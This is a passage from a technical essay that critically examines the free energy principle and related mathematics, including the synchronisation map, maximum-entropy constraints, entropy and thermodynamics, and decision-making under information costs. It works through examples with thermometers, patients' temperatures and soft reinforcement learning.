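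Active states fit the same scheme. Da Costa and colleagues show that the expected active and internal states, given the sensory ones, minimise F. In the Gaussian case, they also minimise a weighted squared distance from the system's average state. This describes a controller with a set point. With suitable sensory variables, it takes the form of PID control, which responds to an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. But the set point is only the system's average state, so even a stone in a stream has a "target" of 12 degrees in this sense if its temperature fluctuates around 12 degrees.

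### Whether the inside or the boundary holds the belief

The lemma concerns the column's expected height, but its actual height fluctuates. Because the scale multiplies height by four, a standard deviation of half a centimetre becomes an error of two degrees. In the steady state, the belief encoded by the column's height diverges from the posterior by 2 nats on average. The average divergence would be the same if the column were permanently stuck at its average height.

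The best estimate of the air temperature from the column alone is 2μ, not 4μ, because half of the column's variance is jitter. The synchronisation map relates two averages at the same boundary state, and is not a rule for predicting the outside from one reading of the inside.

Biehl and colleagues raise a related doubt about what holds the belief. The expected internal state is a function of the boundary state, so anyone who knows the glass temperature can calculate the expected height of the column without looking at it. The column cannot carry more information about the air than the glass does. In the example, knowing the glass temperature reduces the entropy of the air temperature by 0.80 nats, and knowing the height of the column reduces it by 0.26 nats. If the belief belongs to whatever carries the information, there is more reason to attribute it to the glass than to the column.

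Unlike the column, a brain combines inputs over time and stores what it has learned, which could matter. But these differences don't follow from the lemma, which treats the present boundary state as if it contained all the information the inside could have about the outside.

### The original lemma and its replacement

Friston originally made the stronger claim that the actual internal state, rather than the expected one, encodes the belief, and that the flow of the internal states is a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues show by counterexample that this is wrong in general.

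The argument fails for the thermometer. The column's flow, 2b − 4μ, is exactly a descent on surprisal. It is the same descent on free energy only if the divergence between belief and posterior has zero slope at every height of the column and every temperature of the glass. This requires the mean of the belief about the air to stay the same whatever the thermometer reads. That mean could also be wrong by any amount, since a permanent belief that the air is 100 degrees above average would satisfy the equation equally well. If the active states must obey the same equation, there may be no suitable belief.

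Ramstead and colleagues largely accept this criticism but reply that the literature now uses a newer version, based on the expected internal state. Biehl and colleagues agree that this is a different proposal and that their counterexamples don't apply to it. It requires only that free energy and surprisal have their minima at the same point. In the thermometer example, with the glass at b, surprisal has a slope of 4(μ − 0.5b) and free energy a slope of 20(μ − 0.5b), so both reach their minimum at μ = 0.5b.

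Ramstead and colleagues refer to Sakthivadivel for a proof of the newer lemma, but he calls his opening lemma on the subject "purely heuristic". Da Costa and colleagues' derivation is a better foundation, though it gives an exact result only for Gaussian densities.

### Average flow and the movement of one system

Aguilera and colleagues also question the newer version's account of behaviour. It relies on the average flow, the mean rate of change over all the times when the boundary is in a given state. They argue that its defenders treat this as the rate at which the average state changes, and that the two generally differ because the second depends on the system's history.

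Suppose the glass has just warmed from b = 0 to b = 1 and the column is still at 0. The column then rises at 2 centimetres per unit of time. But across all the times in the steady state when the glass is at 1, the column's average height is 0.5 and its average rate of change is zero. This average flow is zero at every glass temperature, so we can't use it to predict how this column will move. Aguilera and colleagues compare statements about average flow to saying that organisms maximise fitness on average, which gives little idea of what one animal will do next.

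Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They also say that the critique misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. Ramstead and colleagues add that the principle has little to say about these linear systems because little happens in them. To explain why, they separate three applications:

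- In mode-matching, the most likely external state has no dynamics of its own apart from random fluctuations, and the most likely internal state corresponds to it. The thermometer in its closed box is an example.
- In mode-tracking, the most likely external state changes over time and the internal state follows it, as a thermometer outdoors follows the temperature through the day.
- In path-tracking, there is no need for a steady state. The claim concerns whole histories: given the path of the sensory states, the most likely path of the internal and active states makes the total free energy along it stationary. This could describe a growing seedling, which never settles into fixed statistics.

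Path-tracking is the most general of these and assumes the least. It also answers the complaint that the principle applies only to systems in a steady state. But Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't determine the specific form of the flow.

The distinction answers only part of the objection. If the glass warms steadily by two degrees per unit of time, the column lags behind, and its reading on the printed scale stays half a degree below the expected air temperature. This error depends on how fast the glass has been warming as well as on its present temperature. The steady-state density alone is therefore not enough to determine whether an internal state tracks the outside closely enough to count as inference, because that also depends on how fast the parts of the particular system change.

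Da Costa and colleagues' simulations illustrate this. They start several linear systems from an improbable boundary state and follow their return to the steady state. Averaged over many runs, free energy falls almost continuously, although circulation can make it rise for a while. In a system with one external, one boundary and one internal variable, circulation first moves the internal variable to states that encode inaccurate beliefs, but it also speeds up the return to the steady state. Da Costa and colleagues explain that free energy falls because probable states have low free energy. Any system returning to its usual states would show the same overall fall.

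### What calling it inference adds

A thermometer counts as performing inference under the lemma, and defenders of the principle do not deny such cases. Sakthivadivel writes that internal states carry beliefs about the environment in any embedded dynamical system "in at least a trivial sense". Ramstead and colleagues say only that systems look as if they infer, just as a falling stone follows a path of stationary action without calculating it.

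The description is somewhat useful because it identifies which variables should be independent and which averages should correspond, and measures, in nats, how far an internal state is from the posterior. But an ordinary account of how the glass, air and column vary together contains the same information.

Inferences can usually also be mistaken, but the lemma leaves very little room for mistakes. Suppose someone replaces the liquid with one that expands half as much. The expected height becomes 0.25b, the synchronisation map becomes 8μ, and the expected height again encodes the correct air temperature. The thermometer's owner would say it now reads wrongly, because the printed scale still has four degrees per centimetre. That judgement requires a standard outside the current statistics, such as the maker's intention or, for an organism, the environment in which its ancestors evolved. Buckley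 and colleagues' temperature-seeking agent could be wrong because its model was separate from the world it lived in.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make that separation explicit in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues prove instead that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model. Their version uses sets of possible states rather than probabilities, and it does not require a steady state or a Markov blanket.

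A thermostat shows how this works. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If it starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the temperature cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20. The heater is always on at 19, always off at 21, and can be on or off at 20.

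An observer who wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs update consistently. After a minute of heating, 19 or 20 becomes 20 or 21. If the sensor then shows 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief is 20 or 21. The sensor has ruled out 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as its belief never excludes a state that remains possible.

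They prove that a system can stay within its good range indefinitely, from a suitable starting state, if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The system may regulate its surroundings, as a thermostat does, or itself, as an animal does with its body temperature. In both cases the beliefs are about the surroundings.

The observer's choices affect the interpretation. If the acceptable range is 17 to 23 degrees, an observer can interpret the same thermostat as believing only that the temperature is between 17 and 22 when the heater is on, and between 18 and 23 when it is off. The narrower beliefs remain valid too. The physical behaviour limits which interpretations are consistent but does not determine a single one. An observer may also attribute a model of an environment that the system isn't in, so its beliefs can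 be wrong about its real surroundings.

Some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without any changeable state, so the theorem assigns it a single, unchanging belief. A detective eliminating suspects is at the other extreme, because each clue changes the detective's state in a way that reflects the case. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the important factor is how closely a system's states are intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet offer a measure.

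Part of their motivation was to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one of Friston's derivations. They compare their map from internal states to sets of possible external states with the synchronisation map, because theirs comes from a set of states that the system never leaves and the synchronisation map comes from a density that never changes. They do not know whether the two maps are precisely related. Their theorem suggests that a physical system can be read as holding beliefs even without Gaussian noise or a Markov blanket, provided that an observer first decides where the system ends and what counts as its success.

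## Constraints that define a persisting system

A doctor who measures a patient's core temperature every hour can summarise the readings as a distribution. This distribution covers the patient's own states and belongs to an outside observer, unlike the fish's belief about the pike. Sakthivadivel and his colleagues claim that an observer can describe any persisting system by maximising the entropy of its states under the constraints that make it the kind of thing it is. On this view, a living person's temperature varies as much as the constraints of being a living person allow.

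### A body held near 37 °C

Suppose the doctor knows only that the temperature x stays around 37 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The constraint function is the squared deviation, J(x) = (x − 37)², and its average must be c = 0.5² = 0.25. The distribution with the greatest entropy is

q(x) = exp(−λ(x − 37)²) / Z.

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2λ), so a variance of 0.25 requires λ = 2 per squared degree. The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ ln(2πe × variance), which is 0.726 nats here. The table compares this entropy with those of two other distributions that meet the same constraint, and with that of the Gaussian for a looser constraint.

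| Distribution of core temperature | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, λ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.726 |
| Two-sided exponential | 0.5 | 0.653 |
| Uniform from 36.13 to 37.87 °C | 0.5 | 0.549 |
| Gaussian, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.419 |

Raising the standard deviation to 1 degree adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of entropy, because the typical range of temperatures doubles. In degrees Fahrenheit, all four entropies would be 0.588 nats higher, but the differences between them would not change.

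Ramstead and colleagues use the term "ontological potential" for a constraint that characterises what it is to be a certain kind of system. The potential assigns a value to each of the system's states. For the patient, that value is 2(x − 37)², where x is body temperature in °C, so it is 0 at 37 °C, 2 at 38 °C and 8 at 39 °C. As with a gravitational potential, the slope gives a force, and Sakthivadivel argues that under simple random noise a system drifts towards lower values of its own constraint function. If the noise alone would add 0.5 squared degrees per hour to the variance of the temperature, a patient at 38 °C starts to cool at 1 degree per hour. With a tenth of the noise, a tenth of that drift produces the same distribution, so the potential determines where the temperature tends to be but not how quickly it returns there.

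Sakthivadivel takes the term "existential variables" from the philosopher Mel Andrews. These are the variables that must stay within certain bounds for the system to keep existing. For a person, they include body temperature and the amounts of energy, fluid and waste in the body. The observer needs only a list of such variables and their bounds, not a full account of what a person is.

These bounds are usually much wider than the range the system actually occupies. Suppose a person can survive at any core temperature from 32 to 42 °C. If survival were the only constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution would be uniform over that range, with an entropy of 2.303 nats, and people would spend a fifth of their lives above 40 °C. The figure of 0.5 degrees comes from measuring patients and can't be derived from the definition of a living person.

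Sakthivadivel allows for this by letting an observer add "accuracy constraints" to those that define a system, after seeing which states occur more often. But with these additions, maximum entropy can reproduce any distribution. For any density p, if J = −ln p and its average is fixed at the entropy of p, the derivation for beliefs gives p itself as the solution, with λ = 1. One of Sakthivadivel's corollaries is that maximum entropy can approximate any process to arbitrary precision, given enough constraints. The claim that a system maximises the entropy of its states is therefore informative only if the observer chooses the constraints before looking at the data.

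A description based on constraints chosen in advance can fail. Suppose a patient has a fever 5% of the time, during which their temperature is centred on 39 °C with the same spread as before. The overall mean is 37.1 °C and the standard deviation is 0.66 degrees. With a Gaussian of that mean and standard deviation, the temperature would be above 39 °C only 0.2% of the time, but the true figure is 2.5%. Like Jaynes's Mr. A, the doctor has left out a constraint, perhaps the proportion of time the patient spends above 38 °C.

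### A stone, a flame and a person

Some systems meet their constraints without acting to keep them. Sakthivadivel's example is a stone on a beach, which warms in the sun and cools at night. It keeps its crystal structure, but it can't roll away from a threat or soften itself to survive a hammer blow. In his terms, the stone merely evidences its existence, while an adaptive system, which acts to keep its constraints, is self-evidencing. He classifies systems by whether they act in this way and whether their statistics change over time.

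| | Statistics stay the same | Statistics change |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | A stone at a single point in time | A stone over a longer period |
| Adaptive | A control circuit | A living thing |

We can't tell the two rows apart by the entropy of a system's states. Suppose a small stone sits in an incubator where the air temperature varies around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, slowly enough for the stone to follow. The stone's temperature then has the same distribution as the patient's, with λ = 2 and an entropy of 0.726 nats. Sakthivadivel accepts that the two kinds of system look alike from outside as long as nothing disturbs them. When someone switches the incubator off, the stone cools to room temperature, while a person in the same room stays near 37 °C by burning more fuel and, if necessary, shivering.

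A flame is harder to classify. Its existential variables are a temperature above the fuel's ignition point, a flow of oxygen and the chemical reactions of combustion. Sakthivadivel points out that these constraints define the flame even if it changes too fast to have a Markov blanket, as critics have argued. He counts it as inert because it does not enforce its own existence.

A candle flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat melts and vaporises more wax, and the hot gas rising from it draws in fresh air. It can recover from a light draught, but not from a strong one. The difference between a flame and a person is better treated as one of degree. An experimenter could measure it by disturbing the surroundings and recording how much each existential variable changes in response. If the room cools by 10 degrees, the stone eventually cools by the same amount, while the person's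 core temperature may hardly change.

Destroying a system doesn't refute the description. If someone crushes the stone, each grain of powder satisfies its own constraints. If the stone melts, the molten rock still has the temperature expected in its surroundings. Sakthivadivel says that when a person dies, the body passes to a new set of constraints. The observer must therefore also choose a period of time, since over a long enough period every human body spends almost all its time at the temperature of its surroundings.

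### Sakthivadivel's Theorem 4.2

Sakthivadivel presents his Theorem 4.2 as the link between this description of a system's states and the free energy principle. The reciprocal thermometer from the discussion of physical boundaries illustrates the theorem. When the glass is at b = 1, the synchronisation map takes the expected column height of 0.5 centimetres to the expected air temperature of 2 degrees.

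In a blog post, *A Working Definition of Bayesian Mechanics (Bayesian Mechanics II)*, Sakthivadivel explains that the theorem inverts this map. An observer in the environment now forms a belief about the column, whereas before we read the column as a belief about the air. The inverted map turns 2 degrees into 0.5 centimetres, and the observer chooses the maximum-entropy density with that mean. Under the theorem, the column's actual states have this density if and only if their average surprisal equals the expected internal state, which is 0.5 here.

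The proof relies on the fact that fixing only the mean m of a non-negative quantity gives an exponential density,

p(μ) = (1/m) exp(−μ/m),

where μ is the internal state. It then equates the average surprisal of this density with its mean. But the average surprisal, as in the earlier example of a waiting time, is 1 + ln m.

| Mean, m | Average surprisal, 1 + ln m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 |
| 1 | 1 |
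| 2 | 1.693 |
| 37 | 4.611 |

The two columns agree only at m = 1, because ln m is less than m − 1 for every other positive m. As with the waiting time, their agreement also depends on the unit. Choosing another density on the non-negative numbers doesn't make them agree at other values of m, since none with mean m has an entropy above 1 + ln m. Among these densities, only the exponential with a mean of 1 satisfies the theorem's condition.

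The mistake is easy to miss because Sakthivadivel often writes the maximum entropy solution as p = exp(−J), absorbing the normalising constant and the multiplier into other terms. With J(μ) = μ, this gives exp(−μ), whose surprisal is μ, so the average surprisal equals the mean. However, exp(−μ) is the exponential density with a mean of 1, and this form allows no other mean. For a mean of m, J has to absorb the constants and becomes μ/m + ln m. The average surprisal then equals the average of J for any m, but only because J is now another name for surprisal, and its average is no longer the expected internal state.

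An exponential density also describes a regulated system poorly. If a doctor knew only that a patient's temperature averaged 37 °C and never fell below zero, maximising entropy would make temperatures near 0 °C the most likely and put the patient above 100 °C about 7% of the time. Sakthivadivel notes that one could constrain the distance from the mean instead, which gives a Gaussian. The average surprisal then depends only on the variance. The thermometer's column has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres at any given glass temperature, so its average surprisal is 0.726 whether its expected height is 0.5 or 1.

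One can repair the theorem by requiring the correct average surprisal, which is 1 + ln m for the exponential density or ½ ln(2πe × variance) for the Gaussian. Among the densities that meet the constraint, only the one with the greatest entropy has that average surprisal. This is Jaynes's original result, and the environment's only role in it is to supply the value of the mean. In a blog post, Sakthivadivel makes the much larger claim that the free energy principle is true "whenever a certain, very generic constraint exists" on a system's entropy. The repaired theorem doesn't support this, because a constraint on a system's states need not make those states informative about anything outside the system.

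Core temperature shows the problem. The stone's temperature follows the air, so it has a synchronisation map. The patient's expected core temperature is close to 37 °C in both cold and warm rooms, so it can't determine the expected air temperature and has no such map. Sakthivadivel himself describes existential variables as independent of key external variables. The better a body regulates such a variable, the less information that variable can carry about the surroundings. The body must track its surroundings in some other way, such as through nerves in the skin, and a constraint on core temperature doesn't specify that part of the system.

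### Order and the second law

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system never falls. Ramstead and colleagues describe the emergence of stable structure as a special case of dissipation, the process by which energy spreads out and becomes unavailable for work. Sakthivadivel likewise describes adaptive systems as engines that keep themselves organised by "eating" order and making their environments more disordered. In his account, they obey the second law as a consequence of maximising the entropy of beliefs about the outside.

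That inference moves from informational to thermodynamic entropy, and changes in the two can differ enormously in size. Suppose a resting person gives off 100 joules of heat per second to air at 293 kelvin. The thermodynamic entropy of the air rises by about 0.34 joules per kelvin each second. Halving the standard deviation of core temperature from 1 degree to 0.5 lowers its informational entropy by 0.693 nats, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin when multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. The air's entropy rises by more than 10²² times that amount every second. The second law therefore allows the person to regulate temperature, but it would also allow far better or far worse regulation.

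Entropy can rise or fall as a system approaches the distribution that maximises it under a constraint. Suppose the temperatures of a large group of patients have a standard deviation of 1 degree during an illness and 0.5 after recovery. As the patients recover, the entropy of the distribution falls from 1.419 to 0.726. If a drug had instead held the standard deviation at 0.25, the entropy would rise from 0.033 to 0.726 after the drug wore off. In both cases, the KL divergence from the steady-state density falls to zero, from 0.807 in the first case and 0.318 in the second. The steady state has the most entropy only among distributions with the same average squared deviation.

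The steady-state density also does not show how much a system dissipates. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* treats entropy production separately from the free energy principle, and extends the calculation of entropy production to almost any steady random process of the kind used here. Entropy production measures how easily one could distinguish a film of the system from the same film run backwards. It is zero for the reciprocal thermometer. Adding a circulation of strength 1 between the air and the column raises it to 5 nats per unit of time but leaves the steady-state density unchanged, so the entropy of the states is the same in both thermometers.

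The claim that order arises because of dissipation is plausible for flames and animals, which fall apart when their energy supply stops, but wrong for a stone, whose crystal structure can last indefinitely with no flow of energy. Even among systems that need a flow, the amount of dissipation doesn't explain the kind of order, since a bonfire gives off far more heat than a mouse. Sakthivadivel says his framework is realistically insightful only near equilibrium, where the underlying flows can be neglected. Living things are usually far from equilibrium.

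### From states to histories

A distribution over states leaves out the order in which they occur. The version of Jaynes's rule that applies to whole histories is called "maximum caliber". It assigns a probability to each possible history by maximising the entropy of the distribution over histories, subject to constraints on averages over those histories.

The fish's model of successive moments is an example. Suppose the fish knows only that a pike arrives or leaves at one step in ten on average. The constraint function J counts the changes in a history. A history of 60 moments has 59 steps, so the average of J is 5.9. The maximum-entropy distribution is then exp(−λJ)/Z with λ = ln 9, so each change makes a history nine times less probable. This matches the probabilities the fish used earlier for each step, 0.9 if the situation stays the same and 0.1 if it changes.

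The distribution over histories has an entropy of 41.6 nats without the constraint and 19.9 nats with it. But the probability of a pike at any single moment is 0.5 in both cases, so a distribution over states would not show the difference. Sakthivadivel regards maximum caliber as the more suitable version for systems whose statistics change, and leaves it to future work.

Kearney uses it to connect the free energy principle with integrated information theory. That theory measures how much observing a system's state reveals about its past and future, compared with knowing nothing about the state. Kearney defines information as the deviation of a system's actual dynamics from a maximum caliber distribution over histories, and derives the theory's measures of cause and effect from this definition. If we measure the deviation as a KL divergence from the unconstrained distribution, the pike's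 comings and goings over 60 moments contain 41.6 − 19.9 = 21.7 nats of information.

The connection between the free energy principle and integrated information theory is limited to the method. Any regular process, including a pendulum clock, deviates from maximum caliber, so the deviation by itself is not a sign of consciousness. Integrated information theory also requires the whole to yield more information than its separate parts do. The free energy principle is not inherently a claim about consciousness, and Kearney notes that the two theories can make substantially different predictions.

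Friston and others have also compared the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle, a much older rule that says a mechanical system follows a path that makes its action stationary. Action is the difference between kinetic and potential energy, added up over time. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, count at least ten publications that relate the two principles, with claims ranging from similarity to equivalence.

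Radomski and Dołęga reject the claim that the free energy principle is equivalent to Hamilton's principle. Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy, and living things constantly lose energy to their surroundings, so if the two principles were equivalent, the free energy principle would not apply to living things. One can extend Hamilton's principle to some forms of friction, or enlarge the system to include everything that receives the lost energy. Radomski and Dołęga examine a model of how tissues take shape that combines simple friction with averaging over many cells. They object that the choice of which groups of cells to average over is largely arbitrary without a theory to guide it. They conclude that the two principles share only a type of mathematical formula, which can suggest new mathematics but can't show that either principle applies to a real organism.

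This rules out equivalence with Hamilton's principle, but not with every least-action principle for systems that lose energy. For a system with simple random noise, the log-probability of a history falls with the squared difference between its rate of change and the rate given by the flow, which already includes energy loss. The patient at 38 °C who would normally start to cool at 1 degree per hour could stay at 38 °C for an hour by chance, but that history has a surprisal 1 nat higher than the one that follows the flow. But the most probable history is derived from the equation of motion, so calling it the path of least surprisal doesn't help to find that equation.

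### Whether the principle is empty or confuses map with territory

Many of these difficulties lead to the same complaint, that the principle is empty. Sakthivadivel states its central tautology as "things which exist, exist", and grants that his version implies nothing special about any particular system. According to Kearney, some researchers argue that even active inference makes predictions too similar to those of other theories to be falsifiable. The usual reply is that the principle itself is mathematics. If so, evidence about a patient, a stone or a flame can support only the constraints that a researcher has proposed for it.

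The other charge is that defenders mistake a feature of their model for a feature of the world. Andrews has raised objections of this kind, as have Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer. A scientist may describe a cell's behaviour with the equations of inference, just as an astronomer describes a planet's orbit with differential equations. The astronomer's description does not show that the planet solves equations, and the critics argue that the scientist's does not show that the cell infers.

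Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, give two answers. The first is that the theory distinguishes the two models. The scientist's model describes the whole system, in which some states track the statistics of others. In their metaphor, the theory maps the parts of the world that themselves act like maps. The second is that anything that estimates the parameters of a distribution is, by mathematical definition, performing a form of Bayesian inference.

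This answers the charge of simply confusing two distributions. In the thermometer, the observer's distribution over column heights has an entropy of 0.726 nats, and the belief about the air that a given height encodes has an entropy of 1.419 nats. These distributions are over different things and can be kept separate. But the critics can accept this and still ask whether the column estimates anything, or whether an observer merely uses it to make an estimate. The definition applies only to things that estimate, so it can't be used to determine which things do.

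Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston's second answer is that, given a set of constraints, the maximum entropy model of a system is the best one available. If the system models its surroundings as well as its constraints allow, it uses the same maximum entropy principle, so a scientist who applies the principle will reproduce the system's own model. They conclude that this blurs the distinction between map and territory, although they accept that there are real cases of confusing the two.

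The argument assumes that the system models its surroundings, which is the point in dispute. It also calls a maximum entropy model "best" only in the sense that it assumes the least beyond the stated constraints. Such a model can still be wrong about the system, and saying so requires distinguishing the model from the system. The doctor who knew only the mean and spread of the feverish patient's temperature had the best model in this sense, but it underestimated the time above 39 °C by a factor of twelve.

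Sakthivadivel wrote more cautiously in 2022 that it does not matter whether an agent is truly performing inference, because the scientist is performing inference about the agent. This position avoids the charge of confusing a model with the system it describes, but it also gives up the claim that the agent itself has a belief or an objective. Free energy minimisation is then a method for describing behaviour, and its results depend on the constraints the scientist supplies.

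## Reward as a constraint on choice

When a system chooses between actions, reward is the most natural constraint for a scientist to supply. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that must pick a direction to flee in. If it tried to compare every possible path, the predator would eat it before it finished. They therefore describe a decision-maker that trades the utility of its choice against the information processing needed to make it.

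Let U(a) be the utility of option a. Let p₀(a) be the default policy, the probabilities with which the agent would choose if it did no thinking at all. Thinking moves the agent to a new distribution, q(a), which maximises

E_q[U(a)] − (1/β) KL[q(a) ‖ p₀(a)].

The KL divergence measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and each nat costs 1/β units of utility. The number β is the inverse temperature. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero, as in the derivation of the posterior, gives

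q(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) exp(βU(a)).

Substituting this back into the objective gives the value of the choice to the agent, after it has paid for its thinking:

V = (1/β) ln Z = (1/β) ln E[exp(βU)], with the average taken under p₀.

Multiplying the objective by −β gives KL[q ‖ p₀] − E_q[βU]. This is the third form of variational free energy, complexity minus accuracy, with the default policy as the prior and βU as the log-likelihood. Gottwald and Braun treat it as a case of free energy from constraints.

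Suppose an agent has two options with utilities 0 and 1, and its default is to choose them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| β | Probability of the better option | Divergence from the default | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1 | 2.30 | 1 |

As β grows, the value rises from the average utility under the default to the maximum utility. At β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the agent gets an average utility of 0.50, and subtracting 0.23 for deciding leaves a value of 0.27. At β = 50, the agent almost never chooses the worse option, but the value is only 0.95.

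### What β measures

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithmic cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability p of what remains, it rises as p falls, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only −(1/β) ln p meets all three. Narrowing ten equally probable options to one therefore costs 2.30/β. Narrowing them first to five and then to one costs 0.69/β plus 1.61/β, which is the same total.

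These assumptions determine the form of the cost function but not its scale. In Ortega and Braun's physical illustration, pushing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p. Turning a coin, a door or a train to face a chosen way follows the same logarithmic rule, but the work per nat differs. So β has to be measured. Additivity may also be wrong as a description of thinking, since someone who has just compared two train routes may assess a third more quickly.

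Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, criticise entropy and KL penalties for tasks with ordered options. A shopkeeper whose default price is £10 would incur the same KL penalty for moving to £11 as to £50, if both were equally improbable under the default distribution. The Wasserstein distance they use instead grows with how far the probability has to move.

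Any theory of this kind also faces a regress, because finding the best trade-off between utility and thinking is harder than finding the best option. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent never solves this harder problem. It draws options at random from its default, keeps the best one so far and stops when its time or energy runs out. Only an observer uses β, to describe the result. This fits Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option.

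To support this reading, Ortega and Braun prove that the best of n draws and the exponential formula with β = n give increasingly similar probabilities as n grows. The probabilities can differ widely until n is large. In the example, the best of five draws is the better option with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, but the formula with β = 5 gives 0.94, and it would take about 27 draws to reach that probability. The theorem guarantees only that the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 under both procedures. For a continuous range of options, the two match exactly, with β = n − 1, if an option's utility is the logarithm of the proportion of default draws that it beats.

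### Objective, floor and exact target

The agent in the table treats reward as an objective, with a fixed penalty per unit of information. The exponential formula also solves problems in which reward is a constraint. These problems seek the distribution closest to the default whose average utility is either exactly c, which is Jaynes's problem with a baseline, or at least c.

These two constraints differ when the default already does better than c. By default, the agent averages 0.10. If its average must be exactly 0.05, it has to choose the better option half as often, which requires β ≈ −0.75, so it avoids reward. Ortega and Braun call the limit in which β goes to minus infinity "anti-rational", since the agent then always picks the worst option. If 0.05 is only a floor, the agent stays at its default, with β = 0. The multiplier on a floor can never be negative, because a floor that the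 agent already exceeds has no effect.

Maximising entropy at a fixed average reward does not by itself describe an agent that wants reward. An exact target suits quantities an agent can have too much of, such as food or heat. If the agent always wants more of something, the constraint should set a minimum, or reward should be the objective.

Even when β is positive, the versions make different predictions when the utilities change. Suppose the agent chooses the better option half the time, and an experimenter then raises that option's utility from 1 to 2.

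| What stays the same | Probability of the better option after the change | β after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Price of information, with β = 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Amount of information, at 0.51 nats | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Average utility, as a floor or target of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first agent thinks harder because there is more to gain. The second cannot think any harder, so it behaves as before. The third chooses the better option less often because it needs fewer of those choices to reach the same average reward. All three make the same choices before the change, so an experimenter who never varied the stakes could not tell which problem an agent was solving.

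### Choices in sequence

Most decisions affect later ones. Let s now be a state that the agent can see, and r(s, a) the reward for taking action a in it. Starting from the last step and working backwards, one computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ p₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)),

where s′ is the next state. Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state. The agent then chooses with probability p₀(a|s) exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning algorithms, has the largest Q in place of the second line, and the soft version approaches it as β grows.

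Suppose the agent can reach the two options in the earlier example only by first picking the less likely of two doors. The doors' default probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1, and the more likely door leads to nothing. At β = 2.2, the choice behind the less likely door is worth 0.27, because the agent will choose wrongly half the time and deliberating carries a penalty. The soft Bellman equation takes these future mistakes into account, so the agent opens the less likely door with probability 0.167 and obtains the reward with probability 0.083. If the agent assumed that it would later choose perfectly, it would open that door with probability 0.5.

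If the default is uniform, staying close to it means keeping the policy's entropy high. The agent then maximises reward plus 1/β times entropy. This is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where reinforcement learning means methods by which an agent learns to act from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account.

The usual form of this objective omits a term for the largest possible entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of actions. This omission matters if that number varies between states. With β = 1, a room with two equally good exits has a value ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than a room with one, even if both exits lead to the same corridor. An agent with no rewards would head for wherever it had the most onward paths. An explicit default policy removes this bonus, because splitting one exit into two also splits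 its default probability between them.

### Planning by inferring success

Levine derives the same policy from Bayes' rule. He adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for each step to record whether the step was "optimal". The variable is true with probability exp(r), where the reward r already includes β. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, he assumes that no reward is above zero. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this. He then conditions on every step having been optimal and infers the agent's actions.

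In the two-option example, subtracting 1 changes the utilities to −1 and 0. With β = 2.2, the probabilities of "optimal" are 1/9 for the worse option and 1 for the better. Multiplying each by its default probability gives 0.1 for both, so the inferred probability of the better option is 0.5, as before. In longer tasks, belief propagation performs this inference by passing messages backwards from the last step. The logarithms of these messages are the values in the soft Bellman equation.

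No agent observes the optimality variable. Levine concedes that his definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary", and its justification is that it leads to the exponential policy. The inference is mathematically valid and lets engineers reuse inference algorithms for planning, but its evidence is a reward rewritten as a probability.

The method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a fish can stay in the weeds, where it will certainly find food worth 3, or cross open water, where it finds food worth 6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. It has no default preference, and β = 1. On average, open water is worth 0.6. Inference scores it instead as

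ln(0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e⁶) = 3.72,

so the fish crosses with probability 0.67. If the alternative to finding food were a pike, at a utility of −100, the score would fall only to 3.70.

The error arises because conditioning on success changes the fish's beliefs about both its action and its luck. Given that it crossed and did well, the inferred probability that it found the food is 0.98, and the fish plans as if that were the real probability. Levine describes this as an agent assuming it can partly control the dynamics of its world.

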